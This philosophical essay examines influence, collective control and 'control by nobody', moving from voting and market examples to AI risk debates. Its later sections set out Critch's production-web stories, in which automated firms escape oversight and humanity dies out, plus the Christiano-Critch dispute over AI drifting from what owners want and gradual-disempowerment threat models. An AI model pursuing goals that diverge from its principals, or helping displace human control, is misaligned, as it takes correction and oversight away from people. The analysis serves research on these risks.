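In June 1914, the driver of Archduke Franz Ferdinand took a wrong turn in Sarajevo and stopped near Gavrilo Princip, who shot the archduke. The killing set off the crisis that led to the First World War. Unless another assassin would have succeeded later, the driver may have affected the century as much as anybody, but he wasn't directing its course.

In *Power* (1987), Peter Morriss distinguishes affecting something, which means altering it in any way, from effecting it, which means bringing it about. He connects power with effecting. The driver affected European history, but he had no ability to bring about a war or prevent one. *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* similarly sets aside what people do when they aren't acting as agents, such as displacing water by falling into a pond.

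One person can also have influence by chance. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. But he acted just as they did and had no more say over whether the prisoner died.

The producers act more deliberately than the driver did. Each one brings about a gain of 2 for itself by expanding. Expanding also lowers the group's total by 7, but no producer can bring about any particular total.

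Brian Barry's "Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?" (1980) includes direction in its definition of power, as Pettit does in his definition of control. Lukes and Haglund's *Power and Luck* (2005) quotes Barry as defining power as an ability to change outcomes "in the direction he desires". Barry defines luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as how much trying raises that probability. In his account, someone has more power the more opposition she can overcome.

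Suppose a council member wants the bridge but doesn't try to get it, and flips a coin to decide her vote. If the others also vote at random, the council builds the bridge with probability 0.5. If she votes for it instead, the probability rises to 0.62, so her luck is 0.5 and her decisiveness is 0.12. If she knows that the other ten all want the bridge, her luck is 1 and her decisiveness is 0. If she knows that they all oppose it, both are 0. Her power is the same in all three cases because she has the same vote under the same rule.

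Someone who usually gets her way may therefore have less influence than someone who usually loses. Ingham and Kolodny imagine five voters who divide in one of two ways. Suppose voters 1, 2 and 3 outvote voters 4 and 5 in 40% of votes, and voter 1 loses to everyone else in the other 60%. Voter 1 wins only 40% of the time, but she is pivotal whenever she wins, because her side has only three votes. Voter 5 wins 60% of the time but is never pivotal, because he always wins by four to one.

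On Barry's definitions, everyone who votes for the bridge in a unanimous council is merely lucky. The eleven can still be in control together, because each one's luck consists of the other ten votes. If all eleven had wanted to stop the bridge, they would have stopped it. By contrast, all ten producers wanted to avoid losing 70, and they lost it anyway.

It can be hard to tell who is lucky and who is powerful. The political scientist Keith Dowding argues that capitalists are "systematically lucky" because they get what they want without having to act. In his account, electoral pressures and short time horizons keep any government from moving to socialism. To test whether capitalists are also powerful, he asks whether they could respond if someone challenged their interests. He also warns against assuming that whenever some people are powerless, others must be stopping them.

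Lukes and Haglund reply that capitalists constrain politicians just by running their businesses, since a government's chance of re-election depends heavily on what capitalists do. They add that some countries, such as the Scandinavian ones, have made political choices that gave capitalists less power, and that describing this power as "luck" hides those choices. Both points seem right, within limits. Dowding's warning applies to the producers, whom nobody is holding back. But we can't conclude from a person's inaction that she has no control when others have already adjusted to what she wants, as the banker would for Ingham's autocrat.

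### Chickens and T-shirts

In large markets it is less clear whether a single act has any influence. Kagan (2011) takes up this question in *Do I Make a Difference?* to defend consequentialism, the view that an act's consequences determine whether it is right. He imagines a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases don't affect what he orders, but a shopper who knows only this has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens, so her expected effect is one chicken. The result is the same for a crate of any size, because a 1/*T* chance of triggering an order for *T* chickens always has an expected effect of one chicken.

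Kagan then corrects this picture. If exactly 25 people buy chickens that day, the order depends on every one of them, whatever their place in the queue. If 67 people do, it depends on none of them, because the butcher would also have ordered two crates for 66. Likewise, the bridge's supporters are all pivotal if the vote is six to five, but none of them is if it is seven to four. But a shopper rarely knows how many others will buy, so her expected effect is still one chicken.

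He also argues that many acts can together cause harm only if at least one of them makes a difference that matters. Suppose a torture machine has a thousand switches, and each seems to raise the current by too little for the victim to notice. With every switch off, the victim says he isn't in pain. If no switch made a difference he could feel, he would have to give the same answer after every switch, including the thousandth, when he is in agony. So at least one switch must make a difference he can feel.

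If Kagan is right, some step between nobody acting and everybody acting makes a difference, but people may be nowhere near it. For the council, that step is from five votes to six, and a vote of eleven to nothing is well past it.

In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, Budolfson (2018) bases a reply on this gap. His example is Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000 of them. If he sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. By Kagan's arithmetic, each purchase would have a one in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 more T-shirts to be printed, so its expected effect would be one more T-shirt. But a buyer who knows how Richard's business works can be almost certain that sales won't exceed 18,000, so the expected effect of her purchase is practically zero.

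Meat producers don't keep 5,000 spare chickens, but Budolfson answers that the reliability of a buffer matters more than its size. Some meat always goes out of date and ends up as dog food, and there is similar slack at every stage between the shop and the farm. Ranchers who lease grazing land from the government tend to raise as many cattle as their permits allow, so a tiny change in the price of beef hardly affects the size of their herds. He compares a shopper to a voter who has reliable information that one candidate is well ahead.

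Kagan accepts part of this in advance. He says that if an informant proved to a shopper that exactly 66 other people would buy chickens that day, her own purchase would have no expected bad effect. The remaining disagreement is about how often shoppers have such knowledge.

Budolfson is right that arithmetic alone can't settle whether one purchase makes a difference. The T-shirt buyer in his example knows that she is far from the threshold, but ordinary shoppers usually don't know that about their own purchases. If a million fewer purchases would lead farms to raise several hundred thousand fewer chickens, the effects of those purchases, taken one after another, must add up to that reduction. A shopper would need a reason to think her purchase is one of those with no effect, and buffers in the supply chain don't give her one.

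Whether a single purchase makes a difference doesn't settle whether shoppers control how many chickens farms raise, because individual influence and collective control can each exist without the other. If buffers absorb each purchase, a million shoppers could still organise a boycott and call it off once the farms changed their methods. Shoppers who think only about dinner, on the other hand, will push the number up and down without steering it towards anything, even if each purchase leads to one more chicken.

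## Would the outcome survive replacing the participants?

Other people can absorb one person's act, just as a buffer can. If one boat stays in port, the rest may catch the fish it would have caught. When we ask whether a participant is pivotal, we imagine that she acts differently while everyone else carries on as before. Under a stricter test, the others can also adjust, and she makes a difference only if the outcome would still be different. Her replaceability is the degree to which they would fill in for her and leave the outcome the same.

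In the ten-producer game so far, no producer makes up for what another withholds. Now suppose that buyers want exactly ten units, and that if some producers withhold theirs, the others supply the missing units in equal shares. Each unit brings its supplier 3 and costs every producer 1, as each expansion did before.

If all ten supply a unit, each gets 3 − 10 = −7. If one withholds, the other nine supply 10/9 of a unit each, so the total is still ten units. The one that withholds loses its 3 and gets −10, and the other nine get about −6.67 each.

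| Producers that withhold | Units from each of the others | Payoff from withholding | Payoff from supplying | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | −7 | −70 |
| 1 | 1.11 | −10 | −6.67 | −70 |
| 5 | 2 | −10 | −4 | −70 |
| 9 | 10 | −10 | 20 | −70 |
| 10 | – | 0 | – | 0 |

Each producer's choice still affects its own payoff but no longer affects the total. In the original game, four producers could gain by holding back together. Here no group smaller than ten can, because even if nine hold back, the tenth supplies everything and makes 20.

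How much the producers dislike the result no longer matters either. Suppose each unit costs every producer *c* instead of 1. As long as another producer is supplying, buyers get their ten units, so each producer bears a cost of 10*c* whether or not it supplies. A producer that supplies also earns 3 for each unit it sells, and it sells at least one, so supplying is better by at least 3 whatever *c* is. In the original game the producers would have stopped once *c* rose above 3, but in this one they could carry on even if *c* were 1,000, each expecting that some other producer would carry on too.

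Most real markets are somewhere in between. If the others replace a fraction *r* of what one producer withholds, its restraint raises the group's total by 7(1 − *r*) and costs the producer 2 + *r*. At *r* = 0.9, it gives up 2.9 to make the group 0.7 better off. People who say somebody else would do their job if they refused it are claiming that *r* is close to 1. That may be true of a deckhand but not of the only engineer who understands the boat's engine.

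Replacement also weakens the grand coalition, which could otherwise change almost any outcome. If newcomers can enter the market, an eleventh producer will supply the ten units even if all ten current producers hold back. To guarantee restraint, a coalition would have to include everyone who might enter, and there may be no way to list them.

### Processes that don't depend on who takes part

The AI researcher Andrew Critch made this kind of replacement central to his account of how AI could end in disaster. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes processes among many agents that tend to run their course whichever agents carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and she catches up. It is also "agent-agnostic", meaning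 that it doesn't depend on who fills which role. The people in front choose the route and the rest follow, but different people may be in front at different times.

Critch adds that talking the whole group out of going to the restaurant is sometimes easier than talking one member out of it. He thinks the same may be true of some paths to human extinction. Correcting or shutting down a particular AI system or company might not be enough to prevent extinction, and might even be harder than changing the structure of society.

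His main example is a story about a "production web". Competing software companies sell AI assistants that can do most of a manager's job, and businesses that don't automate fall behind. The most automated ones trade with one another, and one of them develops software that does engineering too. Eventually these companies can run without any input from outside their network, and most have replaced all their workers. They find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose the records they relied on. Goods are so cheap and plentiful that it is hard to prove in court that anyone has been harmed. By the time people are certain that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the companies too heavily to stop them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen run out, and humanity dies.

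Critch then tells the story again with different agents taking the steps. In one version, AI replaces engineers first and managers later. In another, some banks automate and keep the companies' business, and regulators demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and their economies boom, so the stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. In a much faster version, organisations made up only of software take over within about two years and win people's goodwill with free houses. In every version, automation increases, human control shrinks and people eventually die out.

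Critch attributes this to competitive pressure, which he describes as a control loop. Competition favours faster ways of producing things and eliminates slower ones, including human workers, so the order in which jobs disappear makes little difference to the end result. Like the fish market, such a loop can correct deviations but can't choose a different target, and he advises against treating these processes as agents.

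Critch wrote all the stories and gave them the same ending, so they illustrate the concept but aren't evidence that real economies behave this way. One reader who admired the post objected that it assumes businesses always make the most efficient change available. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against a company that automates. If so, *r* could be well below 1 for years, and a company that refused to automate could have some effect.

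In another of Critch's stories, two countries deter each other with systems that detect attacks, and a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. In one version retaliation is automatic, and in the other human operators are under public orders to retaliate. Both versions end the same way. It is more plausible here that it matters who fills the role. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, but another officer might have reported an attack.

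### Two explanations of one catastrophe

Critch writes that if one of the production-web stories came true, we could explain it in two ways. One is that many agents together destroyed humanity, each playing a significant part but none being the primary cause. The other is that competitive pressure to produce led to processes that gradually excluded people from controlling the world, and finally from existing. He considers the two explanations compatible, like chemical and biological descriptions of the human body.

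The two explanations suggest different remedies. The one based on agents suggests giving all of them strong preferences against human extinction and against pushing people aside. The one based on competitive pressure suggests reducing competition to a tolerable level and finding more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another. Critch thinks both remedies are valuable and arguably necessary.

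The fact that both explanations can be true of the same event does not show that diffuse control and control by nobody are only two descriptions of it, because neither explanation implies that anyone was in control. The first lists contributors, and people can contribute to a result without steering it, as the producers do. We can also explain the village council's bridge in both ways, since seven members voted for it and a majority rule turned their votes into a decision. Both explanations are true there too, and the council was still in control.

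We learn more from the remedies, because they don't always both work. An opponent of the bridge can stop it by changing two supporters' minds. In the fixed-demand game, persuading nine producers to withhold would still leave the total at ten units, but a tax of more than 3 on each unit would stop production without anyone being persuaded. So the two cases differ, even if we can explain each at two levels. If a government could impose that tax, however, the total would be within its control, and the structure of the market would not excuse inaction.

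Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, clarified in a comment under the name tkgilbert that a process is agent-agnostic if roles such as producer and consumer explain the major decisions better than particular agents do. To understand such a process, we should ask whether there are monopolies or unions and whether companies have captured their regulators, instead of studying what individual firms may do.

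Gilbert expected that preventing this sort of failure might require new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms. Critch, in replies to comments, mentioned antitrust law in connection with companies' failure to agree on slowing down. These suggestions could conflict, so we can know that a market's structure causes the failure without knowing how to change it. Breaking up firms may increase the number that have to agree, and rules against collusion may stop them from agreeing.

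### What the owners want

Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, objected that the story doesn't explain why the companies stop serving their owners. If each company's AI is aligned with its shareholders, meaning that it does what they want, it will automate, trade and invest as efficiently as its rivals. But it will do so to benefit the shareholders, who want to stay alive. If food and oxygen were running out, an aligned AI should work as hard to secure them as it does to build factories. It should also warn the board of the danger. Christiano concluded that the catastrophe depends on AI systems that aren't aligned, and that the obvious remedy is to align them.

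Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and that small shortfalls compound. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times, for example, gives practically zero. He imagined an automated chief executive that at first meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the directors want. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell it to act without them, even if it warns them that its decisions will suit them less well. Other boards do the same. All of them wish the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement.

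Christiano answered that a system that keeps the directors happy day to day while drifting from what they really want is a standard example of misalignment. This is partly a dispute about a word, but for the question of control, it matters whether the directors could get the company back. If they could call a meeting and change its course at a bearable cost, they have delegated control. If any board that did so would go bankrupt, the directors no longer control even their own company.

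So the disagreement depends partly on how much an agent loses by acting differently from its competitors. Christiano thought that providing for human needs would cost so little that those who did it would lose ground only very slowly. He estimated that if one investor saves 95% of her income while everyone else saves 99%, her share of the world's wealth will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the share of income saved, her share falls by only about a third, which helps his argument. But if keeping what she cared about meant saving only 50%, the same calculation would leave her with about 1% of her original share.

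Critch was more worried about the early stages, when ruthless companies might quickly outcompete others and their rivals would copy them. He didn't give a mechanism to explain how large this advantage would be, though Christiano repeatedly asked for one.

Another commenter questioned whether companies serve their shareholders even now. A company may raise its share price by polluting the town where its shareholders live, or by destroying a rival in which they also own shares. An AI perfectly aligned with the share price could then act against the owners in every company at once. This supports Critch's view that a company's role can differ from what the people behind it want. It also supports Christiano's view, because an AI that served those people instead of the share price would behave differently.

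Carl Shulman, a researcher who took Christiano's side, argued that governments would step in. He said aligned advisers would tell the leaders of the great powers that they were about to die, and that these powers were few enough to bargain and strong enough to regulate their companies. Critch still personally estimated a chance of 10% or more that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century, until humanity died out. Both sides accepted that bargaining could prevent the disaster, so even in Critch's story the failure to bargain leaves nobody in control.

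### Voters come and go

A stable democracy has both of the properties in the restaurant example. If a citizen moves abroad for a few years, elections continue without her, and she can vote again when she returns. Ministers, candidates and clerks also change, and after eighty years hardly anyone who voted in the first election is still voting. If surviving the replacement of its participants showed that nobody controlled a process, then no stable democracy would ever have been under its citizens' control.

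The walkers control where they eat, too. If they hear that the restaurant has closed, they will go somewhere else, no matter who is in front. They keep heading for the restaurant because they want to have dinner there together, and the one who wandered off catches up for the same reason.

Critch says that not all robust agent-agnostic processes are bad. He endorses a proposal for market-like competition to provide AI regulation, which he sees as an attempt to build a robust process that protects society. He also recommends learning from organisations that do dangerous work with very few accidents. The flight deck of an aircraft carrier, for example, has to stay safe while the crew constantly changes. The navy trains replacements and writes procedures so that safety won't depend on any one sailor. In cases like this, people create robustness deliberately, and it gives them more control.

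A defender of the test can answer that we should look at particular decisions instead of the institution. Elections continue when the voters change, but the results may change too. Suppose only 40% of the villagers want the bridge, and we replace the eleven council members with villagers chosen by lot. The new council will have a majority for the bridge only about a quarter of the time. But ten new producers will lose 70 every time if each considers only its own payoff.

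The replacement test works because the new council members may have different opinions, while the new producers want the same thing as the old ones. If the lot picked seven supporters again, the village would still get its bridge. If we replaced the producers with ten that each cared as much about the others as about itself, none would expand. The important question seems to be whether the outcome depends on what the participants want, and we can test that without replacing anybody.

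### Changing what people want

Suppose, then, that we keep the same participants and change only how strongly they favour or oppose an outcome. The council's decision reverses if two members change their minds. The producers in the original game keep expanding until they mind each expansion three times as much. Those in the fixed-demand game continue however much they mind, as long as each expects another producer to supply.

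This test is better than replacement because it distinguishes the democracy from the producers for the right reason. The outcome also has to move in the direction people want. The price of fish fails this condition because it rises when more people want fish.

The test has to include everyone whose wishes might count. A dictator's policy may survive any change in what his subjects want, but it will change if he changes his mind. The people whose wishes count may also be dead. Germany's constitution of 1949 forbids amendments that would abolish its democratic order, so parliament couldn't lawfully pass one even if every member came to favour it. But this isn't control by nobody, because the constitution's drafters put that rule there on purpose.

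We also have to decide which wishes to change. In the original game, a producer that restrains loses 2 and leaves the other nine better off by 9 in total, so it will restrain if it counts each unit of their payoff as more than 2/9 of a unit of its own. Kinder producers would therefore get a better outcome. It would still be odd to conclude, as a sceptic might, that the actual producers control the outcome, because they would have to become different people to change it. They already want to avoid the loss, and that wish has no effect on what they do.

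When demand is fixed, the outcome might stay the same even if each producer cared about the others' payoffs exactly as much as its own. A producer would have no reason to withhold if any other was supplying, because the group would lose 70 either way. If all ten agreed to withhold, none would want to break the agreement, because the group would then lose 70. A selfish producer would break it to gain 20. So the ten would still need to make an agreement, but caring about each other would make it easy to keep.

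Competition may also undo a change of mind over time. If a few producers decide not to expand and go bankrupt as a result, newcomers who are willing to expand will take their places, and the producers in the market will soon want the same things as before. A voter who changes her mind, however, still has her vote at the next election, so new opinions can build up until they form a majority. A government could similarly keep its majority by taking the vote away from its opponents, but then we would know that the government had done the selecting.

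## Combining the tests, and futures that competition decides

No single criterion has sorted every case correctly so far. The table applies all four criteria to six outcomes and also shows whether each outcome follows what the participants want. A coalition counts only if its members could have organised in time.

| Outcome | Did anyone aim at it? | Would everyone have preferred something else? | Could a coalition have changed it? | Could one participant have changed it? | Does it follow what they want? |
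|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council's bridge | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The producers' loss of 70 | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The price of fish in a large market | No | No | No | Hardly | No |
| The three parties' budget | Only once they signed | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The three judges' award | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The spread of farming | No | Unclear | No | Probably not | No |

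The answers for the producers assume that they choose only once and can't bind one another. The judges' award follows their views on duty, negligence and causation, but not on damages.

Most people would say that the council, the parties and the judges were in control, and that nobody controlled the loss, the price or the spread of farming. The intention criterion gives a different result for the judges, the preference criterion does so for the judges and the price, and the difference-making criterion does so for the producers and the council.

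Two tests match the ordinary verdict in every row of the table: whether a coalition could have changed the outcome, and whether the outcome follows the participants' wishes. The two can disagree in other cases. Buyers who come to prefer cod get it without organising, but hockey players went years without a helmet rule they wanted, even though their league could have made one.

We can combine the two tests by imagining that enough participants wanted something else and organised as far as they could. If they would then have got it, they were in control. The buyers pass because they don't need to organise, and the league passes because it could have made the rule. The producers fail because they already want to avoid the loss and have no way to do it. But whoever applies this test has to judge who could have organised, and may be swayed by the answer they expect.

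### Farming and other unchosen futures

Assadi had already combined several of these ideas in his definition of an evolutionary future. His main historical example is the spread of farming. Farming yields more food from a given area than hunting and gathering, so farming societies could support larger populations. When growing populations fought over land, the farmers tended to win. Foragers had to move away, die or take up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone was a farmer.

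Farmers could displace foragers even if each farmer lived worse than a forager. Suppose a valley feeds either 50 healthy foragers or 500 hungry farmers. To hold the valley, each forager would have to be worth ten farmers in a fight. Early farmers do seem to have been more malnourished and diseased, and the writer Jared Diamond called the switch to farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because no one chose it for humanity. People with Stone Age technology couldn't coordinate across the world.

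He offers this as a plausible reading of the evidence, and it is compatible with people having made smaller choices. A band that began to sow seeds presumably did so deliberately, and may have been glad of the harvest.

Assadi calls a future evolutionary if competition makes the world persistently and significantly different from what the dominant actors would have chosen beforehand, had they been able to. For farming, those actors are the foraging bands, and Assadi thinks most people at the time would not have chosen to destroy the foragers' way of life. Because the definition uses the preferences people had before the change, it avoids the problem with Alexander's rats, whose descendants no longer missed art. It is also less strict than Pareto domination, since a few people may gain from an evolutionary future.

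Any outcome within the dominant actors' bargaining range counts as chosen. Suppose two states both claim 100 islands. If they went to war, each would have an even chance of winning them all, and each would suffer losses equal to the value of 10 islands. Each therefore expects 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting, and does better under any settlement that gives it more than 40. A split of 55 to 45 is within that range, so it counts as their choice, although both wanted all 100.

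Competition alone doesn't make a future evolutionary. Politicians may compete for votes, and firms for customers, because someone set up the contest for a purpose. Assadi contrasts this with competition that emerged from uncoordinated actions and serves no coherent purpose.

That distinction depends on how the competition began, but people can lose control of a competition they set up themselves. Suppose several countries let fishing fleets register wherever they like, to encourage efficient registries. Years later every country wants stricter rules, but any country that tightens its rules alone will lose its fleet. The countries started the competition deliberately, but none of them controls it now unless they can agree on stricter rules.

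The definition also leaves out competition that happens to produce what people wanted. If foragers had wanted to live in farming villages, and wars over land had produced those villages, Assadi wouldn't call the result evolutionary, even though nobody had steered towards it. So an evolutionary future is one kind of control by nobody, in which the people in charge beforehand would have rejected the result.

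### Three ways out, and a lower bound

Assadi describes three conditions that could each prevent an evolutionary future. One is a world government, which could ban unwanted practices that give a competitive advantage. States might gradually hand power to it. At present, international bodies can do little more than offer or withhold benefits, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does when it denies help with civilian nuclear power to countries it believes are seeking weapons.

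Alternatively, one state might conquer the rest after a burst of growth. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration might take some country from 15% to, say, 95%. That looks a little high, because Britain's output grew about 17-fold relative to everyone else's, and the same factor would take a country from 15% to about 76%, though that might still be enough to conquer the rest.

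States could also coordinate without a common government, as they did to protect the ozone layer. Assadi draws on the political scientist James Fearon to explain why they often fail. They may not know how strong or determined the other side is, and they may be unable to commit to keeping an agreement. For example, if two countries agree that the first has a 60% chance of winning a war, they could divide the disputed land 60 to 40, but the first country could then use its larger share to demand more.

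Technology might help with this. States could deposit money that they would lose if they cheated, or jointly build machines to enforce a treaty, but each side would have to trust the machines. A 2015 programming contest asked entrants to write harmless-looking inspection software for an imaginary disarmament treaty. The winning program could misidentify an object with very little fissile material as a nuclear weapon. A state could have used it to get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

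Strong defences would make coordination unnecessary, because groups could live as they liked without losing their land to more competitive neighbours. The foragers of the Andaman Islands may be an example, since for a long time farmers had no ships that could reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will also cut groups of galaxies off from one another.

If an evolutionary future is bound to happen when all three conditions are missing, it must be at least as probable as their joint absence. Assadi writes this as a product:

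P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of the others)

He doesn't put numbers into it. With made-up values, it gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21. If there is also a 20% chance that humanity dies out or loses power to uncontrolled AI first, his adjustment reduces this to 0.21 × 0.8 = 0.168. Both results are lower bounds because a world government might exist and still fail to prevent the drift, for example by breaking up after a million years.

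Assadi concludes that nobody should dismiss an evolutionary future without being very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold. That confidence may be easier to reach than it sounds. Someone who gives each condition an 80% chance, even if the ones before it fail, puts the chance of an evolutionary future at no more than 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 without being very sure of any single condition. But whatever prevented a world government, such as deep mistrust between states, would probably make coordination harder too, so 80% may be too high for the second condition.

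The bound also assumes competition would be strong enough to decide the future. Assadi himself gives some evidence against this. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, apparently at a cost to their economies, and constitutions and religions have lasted for centuries without obviously helping anyone compete. He suspects this freedom from competition is temporary. It exists, he thinks, because people are much richer than they need to be to survive, and because technology changes before competition can eliminate the practices poorly suited to it. Both could end if growth and invention stop. Someone who gives competition only an even chance of deciding the future when all three conditions are missing should halve the 0.21.

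### Who did the choosing?

A conqueror who remade the world to suit his own tastes would have chosen its future in Assadi's sense, even though most of humanity had no part in the choice. The same is true of a small group that decided what goals to give the AI systems running everything, since Assadi counts this as humanity choosing its future if "some group of humans" made the decision.

Assadi's short definition of "evolutionary", a direction that almost no one would have chosen, might even cover the conqueror's world, because he gained control through competition and few others wanted the result. The longer definition excludes that world because the dominant actor chose it. The longer definition therefore distinguishes control by somebody from control by nobody, but not control by a few from control by many.

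Suppose two armed states sign a treaty dividing up a weaker neighbour. The treaty lies within the two states' bargaining range, and the neighbour's inhabitants had no part in it. Giving the inhabitants a seat at the negotiations might not change much, because what each party can insist on depends on what it could get without a deal, and the inhabitants could get very little. Control would be diffuse only if the outcome also depended on what the inhabitants want.

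Assadi doesn't claim that a chosen future would be good. He warns that moving towards a world government increases the risk of a global tyranny, which might last longer than past tyrannies because its rulers would have no rivals to fall behind.

### One event, several outcomes

Whether people were in control also depends on how we describe the outcome. Any one of the ten producers could have prevented a loss of exactly 70, but preventing any loss at all would have required all ten. A vaguer description covers more results, which makes it harder to avoid them all.

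The same is true of farming. People may have decided which crops to sow, when to move their village and which gods to thank for the harvest, but nobody decided that their descendants would live by farming. A historian of religion and a historian of diet could both be right even if they disagreed about whether these people shaped their own future.

Assadi's requirement that the difference be significant excludes trivial details, but someone still has to decide what is significant. It seems best to choose a description based on what we want to know before looking for a controller. Otherwise a fleet owner accused of ruining the fish stock can always answer that she controlled only her own boats.

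### Firms that steer and economies that don't

Her answer may even be true, because control at one level doesn't guarantee control at another. Each firm in an industry may decide exactly what it makes while no one decides how large the industry grows or what it does to the towns around it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could extend this situation to whole societies.

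People influence economies and states deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. But institutions also serve people because they depend on them. A state funded by taxes on wages, for example, has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a blog post from February 2025, Kulveit says that civilisation serves human interests as much as it does mostly because of this dependence. Once human thought is no longer useful to economies, states and cultures, we should expect them to serve people less.

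Competition drives the process, as in Critch's production web, because firms and states that refuse to automate may fall behind. Each loss of influence then makes the next one harder to resist. People without wages have less to spend, so firms respond less to what they want. AI produces more of the culture that shapes their opinions, and a state that no longer needs their taxes can ignore their protests. At first people might keep some influence while their share of it shrinks, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment they could no longer meet even their basic needs.

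None of this requires an AI to disobey anyone. Every firm could control its own systems while nobody controlled the economy, so Kulveit and colleagues think aligning each system with its designers' intentions is not enough.

Control can also differ between levels in other ways. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines individual users, who can defer to an AI without losing power as long as it doesn't distort their view of reality or replace their own values. It treats gradual disempowerment as more permanent, structural and pervasive. A translator could use AI wisely and have more control of her own work than before, while translators as a group lost their bargaining power. Conversely, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* suggests that humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems.

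### Before and after

The people in this scenario lose their leverage over time. Suppose, again for illustration, that taxes on wages provide 60% of a state's revenue. A general strike could then cost the state up to 60% of its revenue. If automation cuts that share to 5%, the same strike could cost it only up to 5%. The people may still have all their votes, but the government would risk less by ignoring those votes.

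*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar loss as a series of small, apparently sensible decisions, each saving time or money. Eventually nobody can remove AI from essential infrastructure and markets without risking collapse. A coalition that could have changed course in the first year may therefore be unable to in the twentieth. If it knowingly let the chance pass, Mills would call that default, even if nobody was in control by the twentieth year.

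The date also matters for remedies. Chin expects much of the work of managing this risk to come late in the process, in handling how AI enters the economy and making sure people's needs are met. If people's leverage falls as Kulveit and colleagues expect, they would have to demand that help when they were least able to insist on it.

People who can't change their situation may still be under somebody's control. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) imagines a dominant power that trains an AI to enforce a constitution. The power stores copies of the AI in several places and reloads the original to check that later versions still have the same goals. Citizens centuries later might be unable to amend the constitution, but its founders would have controlled that result, as the drafters of the German constitution controlled which amendments parliament could pass. Forethought adds that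 a society can also stay the same because its rulers, though able to change it, never want to.

### Would the owners and voters lose their power?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the most detailed reply to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that if AI does all the work, income will go to the owners of capital, who are people. Aligned AI could invest for them, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned and hand out the revenue. People with money would still decide which cultural products succeed. These conditions could leave most people powerless and a few extremely powerful, but they don't explain how everyone would lose power.

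The author finds it especially hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies would lose their power. There are only a few dozen of them, and they could have the kind of AI advisers that Shulman described in reply to Critch. The author guesses that a future in which AI is aligned and all humans still lose power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

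Kulveit answered in the comments that a formal right may stop giving anyone real power. In the thirteenth century the English king had a large say in customs duties and could spend the money. The office that collects them today still acts in His Majesty's name, but the king has almost no say in it. Property rights also depend on a state to enforce them. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power peacefully, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. The example shows that a title can outlast the power that came with it, but it gives little reason to expect owners to lose their power without a fight.

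Kulveit also doubted that a few dozen people control a large state or company, because the person nominally in charge is often more like its servant. If a government's AI systems serve the state as an institution, officials may end up approving whatever the systems propose, and nobody may be in control. If the systems serve the president personally, a republic could become a dictatorship controlled by one person.

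The reply also attempts a stronger version of the argument. In this version, the people who would have to agree include hundreds of company staff, owners and officials, many of whom have come to believe that nothing is wrong. No country will let a rival's AI inspect its systems, for fear of leaks, so nobody can verify a promise. Its author found this version more convincing than expected, but still thought such large changes were unlikely. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many people would have to act together and how well they could check on one another.

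*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a form of corporation for AI agents, replies that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. People may well keep the right to vote, but Kulveit and colleagues question whether governments will still do what voters want when governments no longer depend on voters' work. To find out, we would have to check whether policy still changed when public opinion did.

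In a comment on Kulveit's forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Matthew Barnett argued that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might be good from an impartial point of view. He compared it to the aristocracy's loss of power through economic growth, which people don't generally regret. Such a loss could be good even if nobody steered it. Assadi leaves the same possibility open for evolutionary futures.

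Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that strengthens a trend and leave out the people who would oppose it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on AI use. Jedlička also expects AI to spread differently in the European Union, China and the United States because their institutions differ, and therefore considers a single worldwide slide into powerlessness unlikely.

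This is a fair criticism of any forecast in which people simply watch. But resistance isn't the same as control, and Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He imagines a bloc of people who depend on the AI industry facing a bloc of people it has displaced. The two might obstruct each other and together produce something neither wanted, as Engels described. Differences between countries could help by giving people working alternatives to copy, or they could expose the stricter countries to competition from the rest.

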